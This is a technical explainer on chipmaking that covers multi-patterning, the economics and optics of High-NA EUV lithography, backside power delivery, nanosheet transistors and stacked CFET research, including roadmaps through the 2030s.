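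On the *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Intel's then chief executive, Brian Krzanich, linked the poor yields to the lack of EUV and the defects that came with so much multi-patterning. He said Intel needed "four, five, six layers of patterning to produce a feature" in some cases. Intel was also trying to shrink its circuits by a factor of 2.7, a harder target than the 2.4 for its 14 nm process or the 1.5 to 2.0 for most of the industry.

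TSMC's first 7 nm process, N7, also relied entirely on DUV, and it entered volume production in the same month that Intel announced the delay to 2019. Multi-patterning alone therefore can't explain Intel's problems. One difference was how far each company pushed it. The tightest wires in N7 had a pitch of 40 nm, which SADP can produce from an 80 nm exposure, comfortably above the limit for an immersion scanner. Intel chose a pitch of 36 nm. SADP would have required printing mandrels at 72 nm, right at that physical limit, so Intel used SAQP instead, which adds a second round of spacers.

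Intel was changing other things at the same time. It replaced copper with cobalt in the lowest wires, and many observers suspected that this contributed to the delay. Smith writes that Intel came to believe it had attempted too much at once. Waiting for EUV wouldn't have kept Intel on its original schedule, because EUV wasn't ready for volume production until 2018.

TSMC introduced EUV gradually. Its N7+ process began volume production in the second quarter of 2019. According to Shilov's *TSMC* (2019), N7+ used EUV for up to four layers, matched N7's yields and fit 15 to 20% more transistors into the same area.

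The next version, N6, allows a cleaner comparison because it kept N7's design rules. TSMC (2020) said in its annual report for 2019 that EUV reduced the number of masks N6 needed, and that N6 could make the same products as N7 faster and with better yield. TSMC didn't say how large these improvements were, and it was promoting the process to customers, but they are what we would expect from using fewer masks. TSMC's 5 nm process followed in 2020 with more than ten EUV layers. SMIC, the Chinese foundry, cannot buy EUV machines and still uses DUV multi-patterning for its most advanced chips.

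### Double exposure with EUV

EUV postponed the need for multi-patterning by only a few years. A low-NA EUV machine can print a pitch of about 26 nm in one exposure under typical conditions. *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) lists the tightest wire pitch in TSMC's 5 nm process as 28 nm, just above that limit. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) gives 23 nm, which is below the limit, for N3E, the main version of TSMC's 3 nm process.

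A foundry may want a second exposure even before it reaches the optical limit. Random defects become more common as features get closer together, and dividing the holes between two exposures gives each hole more room. The ends of lines also blur and pull back, leaving a wider gap than the designer wanted. Printing one continuous line and cutting it with a second exposure can leave a smaller gap.

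TSMC used EUV double patterning on some layers of its first 3 nm process, now known as N3B, which entered production at the end of 2022. Outside estimates put N3B at about 25 EUV layers, counting double-exposed layers twice, which is nearly 80% more than at 5 nm. According to WikiChip Fuse, N3B might have needed one more EUV layer without a new way of making contacts to the transistors. TSMC put an insulating cap on each gate so a contact could land up to 3 nm out of place with little extra leakage.

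Patel and Ahmad describe N3B as expensive and low-yielding, and they expected few customers besides Apple to use it. TSMC responded in late 2023 with N3E, which has slightly wider spacing. They list six layers that went back to a single EUV exposure: the contacts, the three lowest layers of wiring and two layers of vertical connections between them. This cut the estimated number of EUV exposures from 25 to 19. In exchange, TSMC gave up some density, as James notes in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*.

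If N3E prints its wires at a 23 nm pitch in one exposure, k₁ is 0.28, the same as the lowest value DUV immersion reaches. The 26 nm figure would then not be a hard limit. TSMC could print finer lines in one exposure, or pay for a second exposure to pack them even more tightly.

Even N3E brought little of the usual fall in cost per transistor. Patel and Ahmad estimate that an N3E wafer costs about 35% more than a 5 nm wafer, though they rely partly on rumours for the price. N3E fits 56% more transistors into the same area for the densest logic, so a dollar buys about 15% more of them. A typical chip gains only about 30% in density because its memory and analogue circuits barely shrink, so on these estimates a dollar buys slightly fewer transistors than it did at 5 nm.

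Double patterning also takes up time on EUV machines. A machine that exposes 220 wafers an hour can complete all the EUV passes for 8.8 N3B wafers or 11.6 N3E wafers in that time. N3B needs six more passes per wafer than N3E, so a factory that starts 50,000 wafers a month would need nearly two more machines for N3B, even if the machines never stopped. Each machine costs roughly $180 million, according to Tom's Hardware.

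TSMC has said it will keep using low-NA machines with multi-patterning for A16 and A14, the nodes that follow its 2 nm generation. It hasn't published how many layers it will expose twice. If a process has 20 EUV layers and half of them need two exposures, each wafer takes 30 passes instead of 20. ASML plans to increase throughput from 220 to 330 wafers an hour by 2030, but in this example that would only keep the output of finished wafers level, unless high-NA machines can print some of those layers in one exposure.

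## What does High-NA EUV add?

High-NA machines raise the numerical aperture of EUV optics from 0.33 to 0.55. On the finest layers, one High-NA exposure can replace two or three low-NA exposures. But the machines cost about twice as much, print half the area at a time and are still slower. Intel began using them in volume production in 2026, while TSMC plans to wait until 2030.

### Resolution and depth of focus

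Standard and High-NA EUV machines reach a similar k₁ in practice. With a k₁ of 0.33, the Rayleigh criterion gives High-NA a half-pitch of 0.33 × 13.5 nm / 0.55, or about 8 nm, which means a line pitch of about 16 nm. imec's *High-NA EUVL* gives the same pitch.

ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*, the specification of its current High-NA model, lists features 1.7 times smaller than low-NA machines can print and transistor densities 2.9 times higher. The density figure is 1.7 squared, so it would hold only if everything on a chip shrank as much as its finest lines. ASML is also comparing single exposures. A foundry that double-patterns its tightest layers already has some of that density, so High-NA would mainly reduce the number of steps it needs.

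Results so far have not reached a pitch of 16 nm. In September 2025 imec printed lines at a 20 nm pitch in one exposure, with gaps of only 13 nm between line ends, according to Semiconductor Digest's *imec achieves new milestones in single patterning high NA EUV lithography*. The small gaps matter as much as the pitch because they may let a foundry skip a separate cut mask. ASML rates high-NA's image contrast 40% higher than low-NA's, which could reduce random defects even in patterns that a low-NA machine can print.

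The wider cone reduces the depth of focus, just as a wide aperture in photography leaves less of the scene in focus. Depth of focus is proportional to λ/NA², so raising the NA from 0.33 to 0.55 cuts it to 36% of its former value. By a common rule of thumb, the total depth falls from about 124 nm to 45 nm. The wafer therefore has to be flatter, and the scanner has to hold its focus more precisely. The resist must also be thinner, so it absorbs fewer photons and wears away sooner during etching.

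### Why the field is half as large

Light strikes an EUV mask at about 6 degrees from head-on, and the incoming cone of light must not overlap the outgoing one. Low-NA optics shrink the pattern fourfold, so the cone at the mask is about a quarter as wide as the cone at the wafer. It extends 4.7 degrees on either side of its centre line, which is less than 6, so the two cones stay apart. At an NA of 0.55 with the same fourfold reduction, the cone would extend 7.9 degrees and the two would overlap. Tilting the light further would separate them but lengthen the shadows on the mask.

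Heil (2015), of ZEISS, presented a way round this using anamorphic optics, whose mirrors shrink the pattern eightfold in the direction of the tilt and fourfold in the other direction. With the eightfold reduction, the cone extends only 3.9 degrees and fits. The mask carries a pattern stretched to twice its normal length in the direction of the tilt, so that it prints with the correct proportions.

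High-NA EUV uses the same size of mask as before, with room for a pattern of 104 by 132 mm. The optics shrink the pattern by a factor of four in one direction and eight in the other, so the field on the wafer is 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 square mm, half the usual 858. A larger mask would have preserved the full field. According to SemiAnalysis' *ASML dilemma high NA EUV is worse*, chipmakers backed the half field because it required few changes outside the scanner.

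Smaller fields also require the scanner to move faster. A wafer that takes 96 full fields takes about 192 half fields, and the mask still travels 132 mm for each one. At 175 wafers an hour, a High-NA machine would have at most 0.11 seconds per field, compared with 0.17 for a low-NA machine at 220 an hour.

### What happens to large AI dies

Each of Rubin's two processor dies nearly fills the 858 square mm field, so a High-NA machine can't print one in a single exposure. Because all the layers of a die must cover the same area, a designer who wants even one High-NA layer has to either stitch two exposures together or make smaller dies. Intel offers its foundry customers both options.

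Stitching means printing the top and bottom halves of the die separately, usually from two masks, so that the wires meet at the seam. Misalignment is one risk, though perhaps not the worst. SemiWiki gives the overlay of the EXE:5200B as 0.7 nm. If the halves line up that well, two ends of a 10 nm wire still meet across 93% of its width.

Stray light is harder to deal with. *Stitching enablement for anamorphic imaging* describes tests on a low-NA machine at imec in which light from each image affected the other. Patterns were also misplaced within 10 micrometres of the border around the mask's pattern. The paper considers an exclusion band about 1 micrometre wide along the seam. This band takes up almost none of a 33 mm die, but designers have to keep their finest circuits out of it.

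Researchers have also tried stitching fine lines directly. *The performance evaluation of at-resolution stitching on NXE* (2025) describes lines at a 28 nm pitch whose ends overlapped slightly at the seam. The dark parts of the masks still reflected about 13% of the light, which added unwanted exposure where the two images overlapped. The researchers reduced this exposure with mask gratings too fine to print. Low-NA tools can print a 28 nm pitch, however, so these tests do not show whether stitching works at the finer pitches for which foundries would buy High-NA.

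Smaller dies avoid the seam and are less likely to have defects. In the simple yield model with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 65% of 429 square millimetre dies would be free of defects, compared with 42% of dies twice that size. But a package with as much silicon as Rubin's would need four processor dies instead of two, and more of its data would have to cross between dies.

### Panther Lake and the first machines

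High-NA's first volume product was a laptop chip. On 15 July 2026 ASML announced that Intel was using High-NA to make some of its Core Ultra Series 3 processors, code-named Panther Lake. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel was already shipping them to customers, at yields matching those from low-NA machines. The processors use Intel's 18A process, which is roughly comparable to TSMC's 2 nm. The announcement doesn't give the number of High-NA layers or the share of processors that have them.

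Intel has qualified those layers on both low-NA and High-NA machines, so the High-NA chips are no denser than the others. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, sees the project as practice. Intel designed 18A around low-NA, and a problem with the new machines would not have stopped the product. The result is good evidence that High-NA can match an established process on selected layers, but little evidence of how well it prints features that low-NA cannot print.

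By September 2026, ten High-NA machines were running at four customers, and ASML was shipping or installing three more, according to *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026). High-NA machines had made more than 1.35 million wafer exposures by mid-July. That is still a small number, since one low-NA machine running nonstop at 220 wafers an hour would reach it in a little over eight months. In September, Intel alone reported more than one million wafers, a total that includes machine tests, research and production.

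The machines also have too much downtime. They were available 84% of the time in July, and ASML was aiming for 90% by the fourth quarter and 93% in the longer term.

### One expensive exposure or several cheaper ones

A High-NA machine costs about $380 million according to Cutress, or $400 million according to Reuters. Van Gerven (2025), in *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*, gave the EXE:5200B's speed as 175 wafers an hour, but the machine reached 135 in acceptance tests in 2026. One likely reason for the gap is that the higher figure assumed a brighter light source. Malik, in *The Future Of EUV*, links that figure to the 1,000-watt source, which is still in development.

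Dividing the price of a machine by the number of layers it can finish in an hour gives a rough measure of what the exposures cost:

| How the foundry prints one layer | Finished layers per hour | Machine price per hourly layer |
|---|---|---|
| Low-NA, one exposure | 220 | $0.8 million |
| Low-NA, two exposures | 110 | $1.6 million |
| Low-NA, three exposures | 73 | $2.5 million |
| High-NA, at 175 wafers an hour | 175 | $2.2 million |
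| High-NA, at 135 wafers an hour | 135 | $2.8 million |

These figures are based on prices of $180 million for a low-NA machine and $380 million for a High-NA one. Counting exposure alone, High-NA costs more than double patterning at either speed. It costs less than triple patterning at 175 wafers an hour but not at 135. The comparison is somewhat unfair to High-NA because its speed is rated at a dose of 50 mJ/cm², while the low-NA speed is rated at 30 mJ/cm².

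According to Cutress, IBM similarly put the cost of a High-NA exposure at about two and a half times that of a low-NA one. SemiAnalysis concluded that low-NA would stay cheaper until a pattern needed three or more masks, and that High-NA would become cheaper for most layers around 2030.

Faster High-NA machines may not be enough to reach the cost crossover. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) reports that ASML expects 180 wafers an hour by the end of the decade in one operating mode and more than 210 in another. Low-NA machines should reach 330 around the same time. If prices stayed the same, a High-NA exposure would then cost three to four times as much as a low-NA one, a wider gap than IBM's. The crossover would have to come from patterns that need a third low-NA exposure, or from savings outside the scanner.

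Those savings can be large because when High-NA eliminates an exposure, it also eliminates that exposure's mask and processing steps. Intel cut some layers from 40 process steps to fewer than 10, according to SemiWiki. At the failure rate assumed earlier, avoiding 30 steps would save about nine of a wafer's 64 large dies. The savings are greatest where one exposure replaces three. ASML says some customers have achieved this, according to All About Industries' *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV*.

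High-NA can also free up low-NA machines. At 135 wafers an hour, a High-NA machine that replaces three low-NA exposures with one does the work of 1.8 low-NA machines. Naga Chandrasekaran, who runs Intel's foundry business, said in ASML's July announcement that qualifying the High-NA option was already helping Intel's existing machines produce more. The extra capacity could justify the price of a High-NA machine for a chipmaker that can't get enough low-NA machines, even if each layer costs more.

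### Who adopts it, and when

Chandrasekaran also argues that starting early prepares Intel for denser and faster chips on later nodes. Intel plans to use High-NA for 14A, the node after 18A, from 2027 or 2028. Van Gerven reported in 2025 that Intel has also kept a low-NA version of 14A that customers can use without redesigning their chips.

TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that cost was the main reason the company was not yet using High-NA in production. TrendForce's *TSMC Rejects High-NA EUV Investment Concerns, Confirms Purchase for R&D Use* (2026) reports that TSMC had already bought machines for research. In a Reuters article reposted on SemiWiki, Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, gave a second reason, saying that TSMC's researchers had done exceptionally well at getting more out of existing EUV machines while keeping to an aggressive roadmap.

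TSMC owned 56% of the world's installed EUV systems in 2023, according to TrendForce's *Behind TSMC’s High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026), so it benefits greatly from any method that extends their use. But the gains from one node to the next can be modest. A13, which TSMC plans for 2029, reduces die area by only about 6% compared with A14.

In September 2026, TSMC and ASML jointly announced that TSMC intends to use High-NA in volume production from 2030 (ASML, 2026). TSMC expects the number of High-NA layers to rise as transistors for AI chips become more complex. Since TSMC makes nearly all AI logic dies, most AI accelerators will probably have no High-NA layers in their processors before 2030.

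High-NA may be used for AI accelerators' memory before their logic. Samsung plans to use it for volume production of DRAM by 2028, according to a joint announcement with ASML (2026), and SK hynix has the same target year. The DRAM dies in HBM fit within High-NA's half field, so memory makers don't need to stitch exposures together. An ASML executive said High-NA could serve up to five future generations of conventional DRAM, according to TrendForce. For logic, Samsung aims to use it in a 1 nm process around 2030.

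### Larger masks and a still higher NA

ASML and its customers now want the larger masks that chipmakers once rejected. With an eightfold reduction, a full 33 mm field needs a pattern 264 mm long, which would fit on a mask 12 inches (305 mm) long but not on today's 6-inch square masks. ASML and TSMC aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and production-ready machines by 2033. Intel has promoted a 6 by 12 inch format for more than three years, and Samsung has joined ASML and TSMC's initiative.

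The new masks would let High-NA machines print the largest AI dies without a seam. Marco Pieters, ASML's chief technology officer, told Reuters that productivity would rise by 40% if the industry managed the change (KSL, *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools*). That would raise output from today's 135 wafers an hour to about 189. The mask would make half as many sweeps per wafer, each twice as long, so the machine would lose less time stopping and reversing.

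Most of the difficulty in moving to larger reticles is outside the scanner. Nearly all mask-making equipment would have to be replaced, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Are Larger Reticle Sizes On The Horizon?*. Mask makers would have to make that investment years before High-NA production reached full volume, which helps explain why ASML wants the largest chipmakers to commit together.

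ASML has also proposed "Hyper-NA" machines with an NA of 0.75 or more. Jos Benschop of ASML said in 2026 that the industry would probably need them by the second half of the 2030s to keep printing its finest layers in one exposure. According to Malik, the optics would not have to be drastically larger, so ASML could reuse much of the High-NA machine. At an NA of 0.75 and a k₁ of 0.33, the half-pitch would be about 5.9 nm, but the depth of focus would again fall by almost half, to about 24 nm. Even an NA of 1, the theoretical ceiling in a vacuum, would reduce the half-pitch only to about 4.5 nm.

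## How are transistors being stacked in three dimensions?

Finer printing helps only if the transistors still switch off properly at the smaller size. Flat transistors stopped doing so years ago, well before scanners reached their resolution limits. Chipmakers have since redesigned the transistor twice, first as an upright fin and then as a stack of thin sheets. Now they are moving its power wires to the back of the wafer, and in research they are building one transistor on top of another.

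### Why short gates leak

In a flat transistor, the gate lies on top of the channel. When the transistor is off, an electrical barrier under the gate keeps electrons in the source from reaching the drain. The drain's electric field lowers this barrier. In a long channel, that field fades before it gets near the source, but in a short one it reaches most of the way. It has the most effect deep in the silicon, where the gate's field is weakest, so electrons leak through there.

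Engineers measure the gate's control by the subthreshold swing, the change in gate voltage needed to change the current tenfold. At room temperature, the swing of an ordinary transistor can't be less than about 60 millivolts, because of the same thermal voltage that ended Dennard scaling. If a transistor turns on at 0.3 volts and has a swing of 60 millivolts, lowering the gate to zero cuts the current 100,000-fold. With a swing of 100 millivolts, it cuts the current only 1,000-fold, so the transistor leaks 100 times as much.

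Leakage adds up on a large die. If half of a Rubin die's 168 billion transistors are off at any moment and each leaks a tenth of a nanoamp at 0.7 volts, the die wastes about 6 watts. A hundred times the leakage would waste nearly 600 watts, not counting the power used for computation.

The remedy is to keep all of the channel close to the gate, either with thinner silicon or with a gate on more sides.

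### Fins and sheets

A FinFET turns the channel on its edge to make a fin. The gate wraps over the fin's top and both sides, so no part of the channel is more than a few nanometres from it. Intel put FinFETs into production at its 22 nm node in 2012, and the other leading chipmakers followed. TSMC still used FinFETs at 3 nm, the node used for Nvidia's Rubin GPUs.

Fins also carry more current for the space they occupy. A fin 50 nm tall and 6 nm wide has 106 nm of surface under the gate, but at the pitch of the process described earlier, it takes up only 22.5 nm of the wafer's width.

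However, the gate doesn't cover the fin's underside, and a shorter gate needs a thinner fin. Designers can also adjust a transistor's strength only by adding or removing whole fins, so they have few options in a small cell with room for just one or two.

In a nanosheet transistor, the gate surrounds each silicon sheet on all four sides. To make one, the foundry grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches them into narrow strips and then dissolves the silicon-germanium with a chemical that leaves the silicon intact. The remaining silicon sheets are stacked one above another between the source and the drain. Designers can make the sheets wider for more current or narrower to save power.

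Filling the gaps between nanosheets is difficult because material deposited from above doesn't directly reach the sheets' undersides. Koch and Patel (2025) say in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory* that this is a main reason nanosheet processes rely more on atomic layer deposition, which builds a film evenly on every exposed surface.

TSMC's first nanosheet process is N2, its 2 nm node. Compared with the 3 nm generation, it is 15% faster or uses 30% less power, and its density is just over 15% higher. Some of this improvement comes from changes other than the new transistor shape. Koch and Patel report that a better tungsten contact to the gate raised the speed of a test circuit by more than 6%, which could be a sizeable part of the 15% speed gain.

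Nanosheets also helped make on-chip memory denser after it had almost stopped shrinking. The densest SRAM blocks in both TSMC's N2 and Intel's 18A hold 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025).

### Power from the back of the wafer

Until recently, power and signals shared the layers of wiring above the transistors. Power had to pass down through all of these layers, and the lowest wires are the thinnest and most resistive. A chip that draws 1,000 watts at 0.7 volts needs about 1,400 amps. If the wires lose 0.05 volts, 7% of the power turns into heat before it reaches a transistor, and the lower voltage slows the transistors.

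Backside power delivery moves the power wires underneath the transistors. The foundry builds the transistors and signal wiring as usual, bonds that side to a second wafer, turns the pair over and removes nearly all of the original silicon. It then etches contacts to the transistors from behind and adds the power wires, which can be thick. According to a SemiWiki forum post about imec's 2025 roadmap, their initial pitch is 65 to 160 nm, roughly three to seven times that of the tightest signal wires at the 3 nm node.

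Intel was the first to put backside power delivery into production, in its 18A process, under the name PowerVia. TSMC's version, Super Power Rail, comes with its A16 process. AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* explains that PowerVia connects to the cell or the transistor's contact, while Super Power Rail connects directly to each source and drain. TSMC's approach saves the most area but is the most complex and expensive. AnandTech suggests this may be why TSMC dropped its plan to include backside power in N2P, the improved version of N2.

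Backside power also creates new problems that require extra work from chip designers, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update*. One is heat, because the silicon that the foundry grinds away used to spread heat sideways from the busiest parts of the chip.

### Gains per node

TSMC and Intel report these gains for their own processes. The "A" in the newer process names stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A16 means "1.6 nm".

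| Process | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | 3 nm generation | +15% | −30% | more than +15% | began in late 2025 |
| TSMC A16 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | +8–10% | planned for Q4 2026 |
| TSMC A14 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | more than +20% (logic only) | planned for 2028 |
| Intel 18A | Intel 3 | up to +15% performance per watt | – | about +30% | under way |
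| Intel 18A-P | 18A | +9% | more than 18% better energy efficiency | – | – |

The figures for A16 and 18A-P come from VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026). TSMC has finished developing and verifying A16, according to a DigiTimes report carried in Longport's *Tailored for AI High-Performance Computing, TSMC's 1.6nm-class A16 Process Targets Mass Production*. A16 is aimed at AI and other high-performance chips, which benefit most from moving the power wiring because theirs is the densest.

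All of these gains are far smaller than the doubling every two years associated with Moore's law. At 15% every two years, density takes about ten years to double. From TSMC's 3 nm generation to A14, density would rise by about 38% (1.15 × 1.20) in roughly five years. At the Moore's law rate, it would have multiplied by 5.7 over the same period.

Improvements in speed and power use are also smaller than they were under Dennard scaling, which delivered both at once. A designer using N2 must choose between more speed and less power, or accept a smaller improvement in each.

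### Stacking the two transistor types

The n-type and p-type transistors in today's logic gates sit side by side, with a gap between them for insulation. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one type on top of the other.

TechInsights' *IBM’s NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET* traces the idea of stacking transistors to the French research institute CEA-Leti around 2006, while eeNews Europe's *Intel, TSMC both set to report on stacked CFETs at IEDM* credits it to imec in 2018.

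Chipmakers need to stack transistors because circuits have little room left to shrink sideways. Designers build logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits arranged in rows. A cell's width depends on the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, and its height depends on the room needed by the two transistor types and their wires. In the CFETs that TSMC showed in 2023, the gate pitch was 48 nm and the gate itself was 15 nm long. The other 33 nm had to hold an electrical contact and the insulation on either side of it, neither of which shrinks easily. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports that imec expects the gate pitch to stall at 42 nm. After that, gains in density have to come mostly from shorter cells.

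Stacking the n-type and p-type transistors removes the gap between them from the cell's height. TSMC's *Complementary Field-Effect Transistor (CFET) Demonstration at 48nm Gate Pitch* (Liao, Yang and colleagues) puts the benefit at 1.5 to 2 times the density at the same gate pitch, which makes a cell a third to a half smaller. Koch and Patel use 1.5.

The saving is usually less than half because the two layers need wires between them. In an inverter, for example, the upper and lower transistors share an output, so a vertical connection has to take up space beside the stack. Suppose a flat cell is 100 nm tall, with 25 nm for each transistor type, 30 nm for the gap between them and 20 nm for the edges. Stacking removes the gap and one of the transistors, leaving 45 nm. If the vertical connection needs another 20 nm, the cell is 65 nm tall and the saving is 35%.

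imec's answer is a cell with two rows of stacked transistors that share one set of vertical connections between them, as imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes. imec measures cell height in tracks, each the width of one wire and its gap. It expects nanosheet cells to reach 5.5 tracks at A10, a node due around 2030, and CFET cells eventually to reach three.

A denser circuit isn't necessarily faster. imec simulated a chain of 15 inverters at A7, the node after A10, and found that CFETs could roughly match the speed of 2 nm nanosheets if designers reduced unwanted capacitance around the gates. Smaller cells have narrower sheets, which carry less current, so shrinking them further would require additional changes to maintain speed.

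### Building both at once or bonding two layers

A monolithic CFET is one in which the foundry makes both transistors in a single sequence. TSMC's process shows how this works:

1. The foundry grows silicon and silicon-germanium layers for both transistors in one tall stack. A layer richer in germanium separates the upper sheets from the lower ones.
2. EUV exposures define the strips and temporary gates. An etch then opens the places where the sources and drains will go.
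3. A further etch attacks silicon-germanium at a rate that depends on its germanium content. This lets the foundry replace the middle layer with insulation without destroying the others.
4. With a protective film over the upper sheets, the foundry grows p-type sources and drains on the lower ones. It covers these with insulation, etches the insulation back to the right depth and grows n-type sources and drains above.
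5. The foundry removes the temporary gates and the remaining silicon-germanium, then wraps the sheets in an insulating film and metal.

The fourth step is especially delicate. In TSMC's devices, the n-type transistors had more unwanted resistance than the p-type ones, which the company attributed partly to the depth of that etch.

The alternative is a sequential CFET, in which the foundry patterns the upper and lower transistors separately, each with its own masks. Each step is easier, but the foundry has to do some critical steps twice. imec's version also requires turning the wafer over twice, which distorts it and makes the layers harder to align. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* concludes that monolithic CFETs are the faster route to production until alignment improves.

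IBM's Nanostack, announced in June 2026, joins transistors from two wafers with a very thin insulating bond. Each transistor has three sheets about 5 nm thick, according to Futurum's *Look Past IBM’s 0.7nm Label*, and IBM can choose the best materials for each layer independently. IBM claims up to 50% more performance or 70% better energy efficiency than its 2 nm process, as Shilov (2026) reports in *IBM goes sub-1nm, develops 0.7nm-class technology*. That comparison spans several generations of research, so it doesn't isolate the effect of stacking.

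imec compromises between these approaches by bonding two wafers while they carry only plain silicon and silicon-germanium layers, then building both transistors in one sequence. Alignment hardly matters because the wafers have no transistors yet. Bonding helps because electrons and the positive charges in p-type silicon move most easily along different crystal directions, and it lets each layer use the direction that suits it. In imec's simulations, the best combination raised the current by up to 20%. This bonding joins layers within one die, whereas packaging joins finished dies.

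### Heat, contacts and cooling

Making a transistor takes several very hot steps. In a sequential CFET, the lower transistor is already complete when the upper one is built, so the heat can ruin the lower one's gate. Either the lower transistor has to tolerate more heat or the upper one has to be made at lower temperatures. IBM took the first approach, and at the 2026 VLSI conference it presented a lower p-type transistor that stays stable above 900 °C. After IBM built an n-type transistor on top, the lower one still had a subthreshold swing of about 70 millivolts per decade.

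Heat is also a problem in making monolithic CFETs. Chips need transistors with several different switching voltages, and a common way to adjust them is to diffuse lanthanum through the gate's insulation at high temperature. imec instead puts the lanthanum between two thin layers of insulation, so it travels a shorter distance and needs less heat. In a test, this method shifted the switching voltage by about 30 millivolts, though imec could measure only the upper transistors.

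The lower transistor is harder to contact, because a connection from above has to go down a deep, narrow hole past the upper one. With backside power, the foundry can reach the lower transistor from below. According to StatNano (2023), this considerably simplified the circuit in Intel's 2023 inverter.

imec had trouble with these backside contacts at first. Only 45% of its lower transistors worked. The lower sources and drains were growing partly out of the silicon beneath them, which made their size unpredictable and left less room for metal. Adding a layer of insulation underneath stopped this. In results from 2026, the resistance fell to less than a quarter of its former value, the current rose fivefold and 85% of the lower transistors worked.

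Samsung and IBM tried a different solution in 2024. They made the lower sheets wider than the upper sheets so that contacts from above could reach the lower ones directly. Koch and Patel expect this to reduce density, although increasing density is the main reason for stacking.

Cooling may be the most lasting problem. If a CFET process fits 1.5 times as many transistors into each square millimetre, each transistor has to use a third less power to keep the heat per square millimetre constant. A 30% saving, like N2's, would nearly be enough, but with a 15 to 20% saving, like A16's, the heat would rise by 20 to 28%. Insulation also surrounds the transistors, and little silicon is left below them to carry heat away. imec is considering a bottom insulator that conducts heat well, but it has not yet shown one working in a CFET.

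### What chipmakers have demonstrated

Researchers report most CFET results at two annual conferences, IEDM in December and VLSI in June. TSMC reached an early milestone in 2023, when it reported that more than 90% of its stacked transistors worked and that they carried a million times as much current when on as when off. But TSMC made the n-type and p-type test devices on separate wafers, and the curves it published came from better-than-average dies. A 90% success rate is also far too low for circuits, because only about 4% of 30-transistor circuits would work.

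Progress since then has been mostly about getting more transistors to work together:

| Conference | Developer | Gate pitch | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEDM 2024 | TSMC | 48 nm | An inverter with contacts on the back |
| IEDM 2024 | imec | 60 nm | Stacked transistors, with the lower one contacted from the back |
| IEDM 2025 | TSMC | – | A ring oscillator and SRAM |
| IEDM 2025 | imec | – | Stacked transistors with a different crystal direction in each layer |
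| VLSI 2026 | Samsung | 42 nm | n-type and p-type transistors with three sheets each |
| VLSI 2026 | Intel | 45 nm | Inverters running at 0.3 to 1 volt |
| VLSI 2026 | IBM | – | An n-type transistor over a heat-resistant p-type one |

TSMC seems to be ahead on circuits. It built a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters that switches continuously and is a standard test of speed, with around 1,000 transistors, according to TrendForce. For a circuit of that size to have a 50% chance of working, each transistor must have a 99.93% chance of working. In *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) thought TSMC had got much further than anyone expected. But a Rubin die has 168 million times as many transistors.

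Samsung's stacked transistors have the smallest gate pitch, at 42 nm. imec expects the industry to stall at that pitch, so the transistors are already about as close together as production would require. They are still individual devices, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung pushes vertical transistor design as chip scaling hits limits*, calls the result a research milestone. Intel's inverters are slightly larger but combine several features that a production process would need, including backside power and a direct connection between the two layers. Intel puts the p-type transistor on top, while TSMC puts the n-type on top.

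### When CFETs might reach production

No chipmaker has announced a production date for CFETs, and imec keeps pushing back its forecast. Its 2025 roadmap projected them for 2031. By mid-2026 the date had moved to about 2033, at the A7 node. In November 2026 imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said commercial use would have to wait for the 0.5 nm generation in 2036, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (*跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年*, 2026).

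IBM is more optimistic and says Nanostack could be in mass production around 2031 at the earliest. IBM no longer runs its own leading-edge factories, so a manufacturer would have to adopt the technology. The history of nanosheets suggests a later date. IBM first showed a nanosheet transistor in 2014, and TechInsights notes that nanosheets took more than ten years to reach production, even though they were a smaller change than CFETs.

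For the A10 node, imec proposes an interim design called the forksheet, a nanosheet design with insulating walls that let neighbouring transistors sit closer together. At A7, some chipmakers may keep developing nanosheets or divide a chip's functions among several layers instead.

Even with CFETs, density would increase more slowly than it once did. TrendForce gives imec's targets as a 42 nm gate pitch and 64 nm cell height for A5 in 2035–2036, then 39 nm and 50 nm for A3 in 2038. Based on pitch times height, cells would be about 27% smaller, or 1.4 times as dense, after two or three years.

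### Channels a few atoms thick

Gates will eventually have to get shorter again, and the channels will have to get thinner with them. Wong and colleagues say that gates shorter than about 10 nm need channels well under 5 nm thick. At these gate lengths, some electrons also cross the barrier by quantum tunneling, without enough energy to get over it.

Silicon conducts less well when it is very thin, because electrons scatter off its surfaces. Two-dimensional materials have much less of this scattering. A single layer of molybdenum disulfide, for example, is three atoms thick and has no loose bonds on its surface. Electrons also tunnel through it less readily than through silicon. Researchers use it for n-type transistors and tungsten diselenide for p-type ones.

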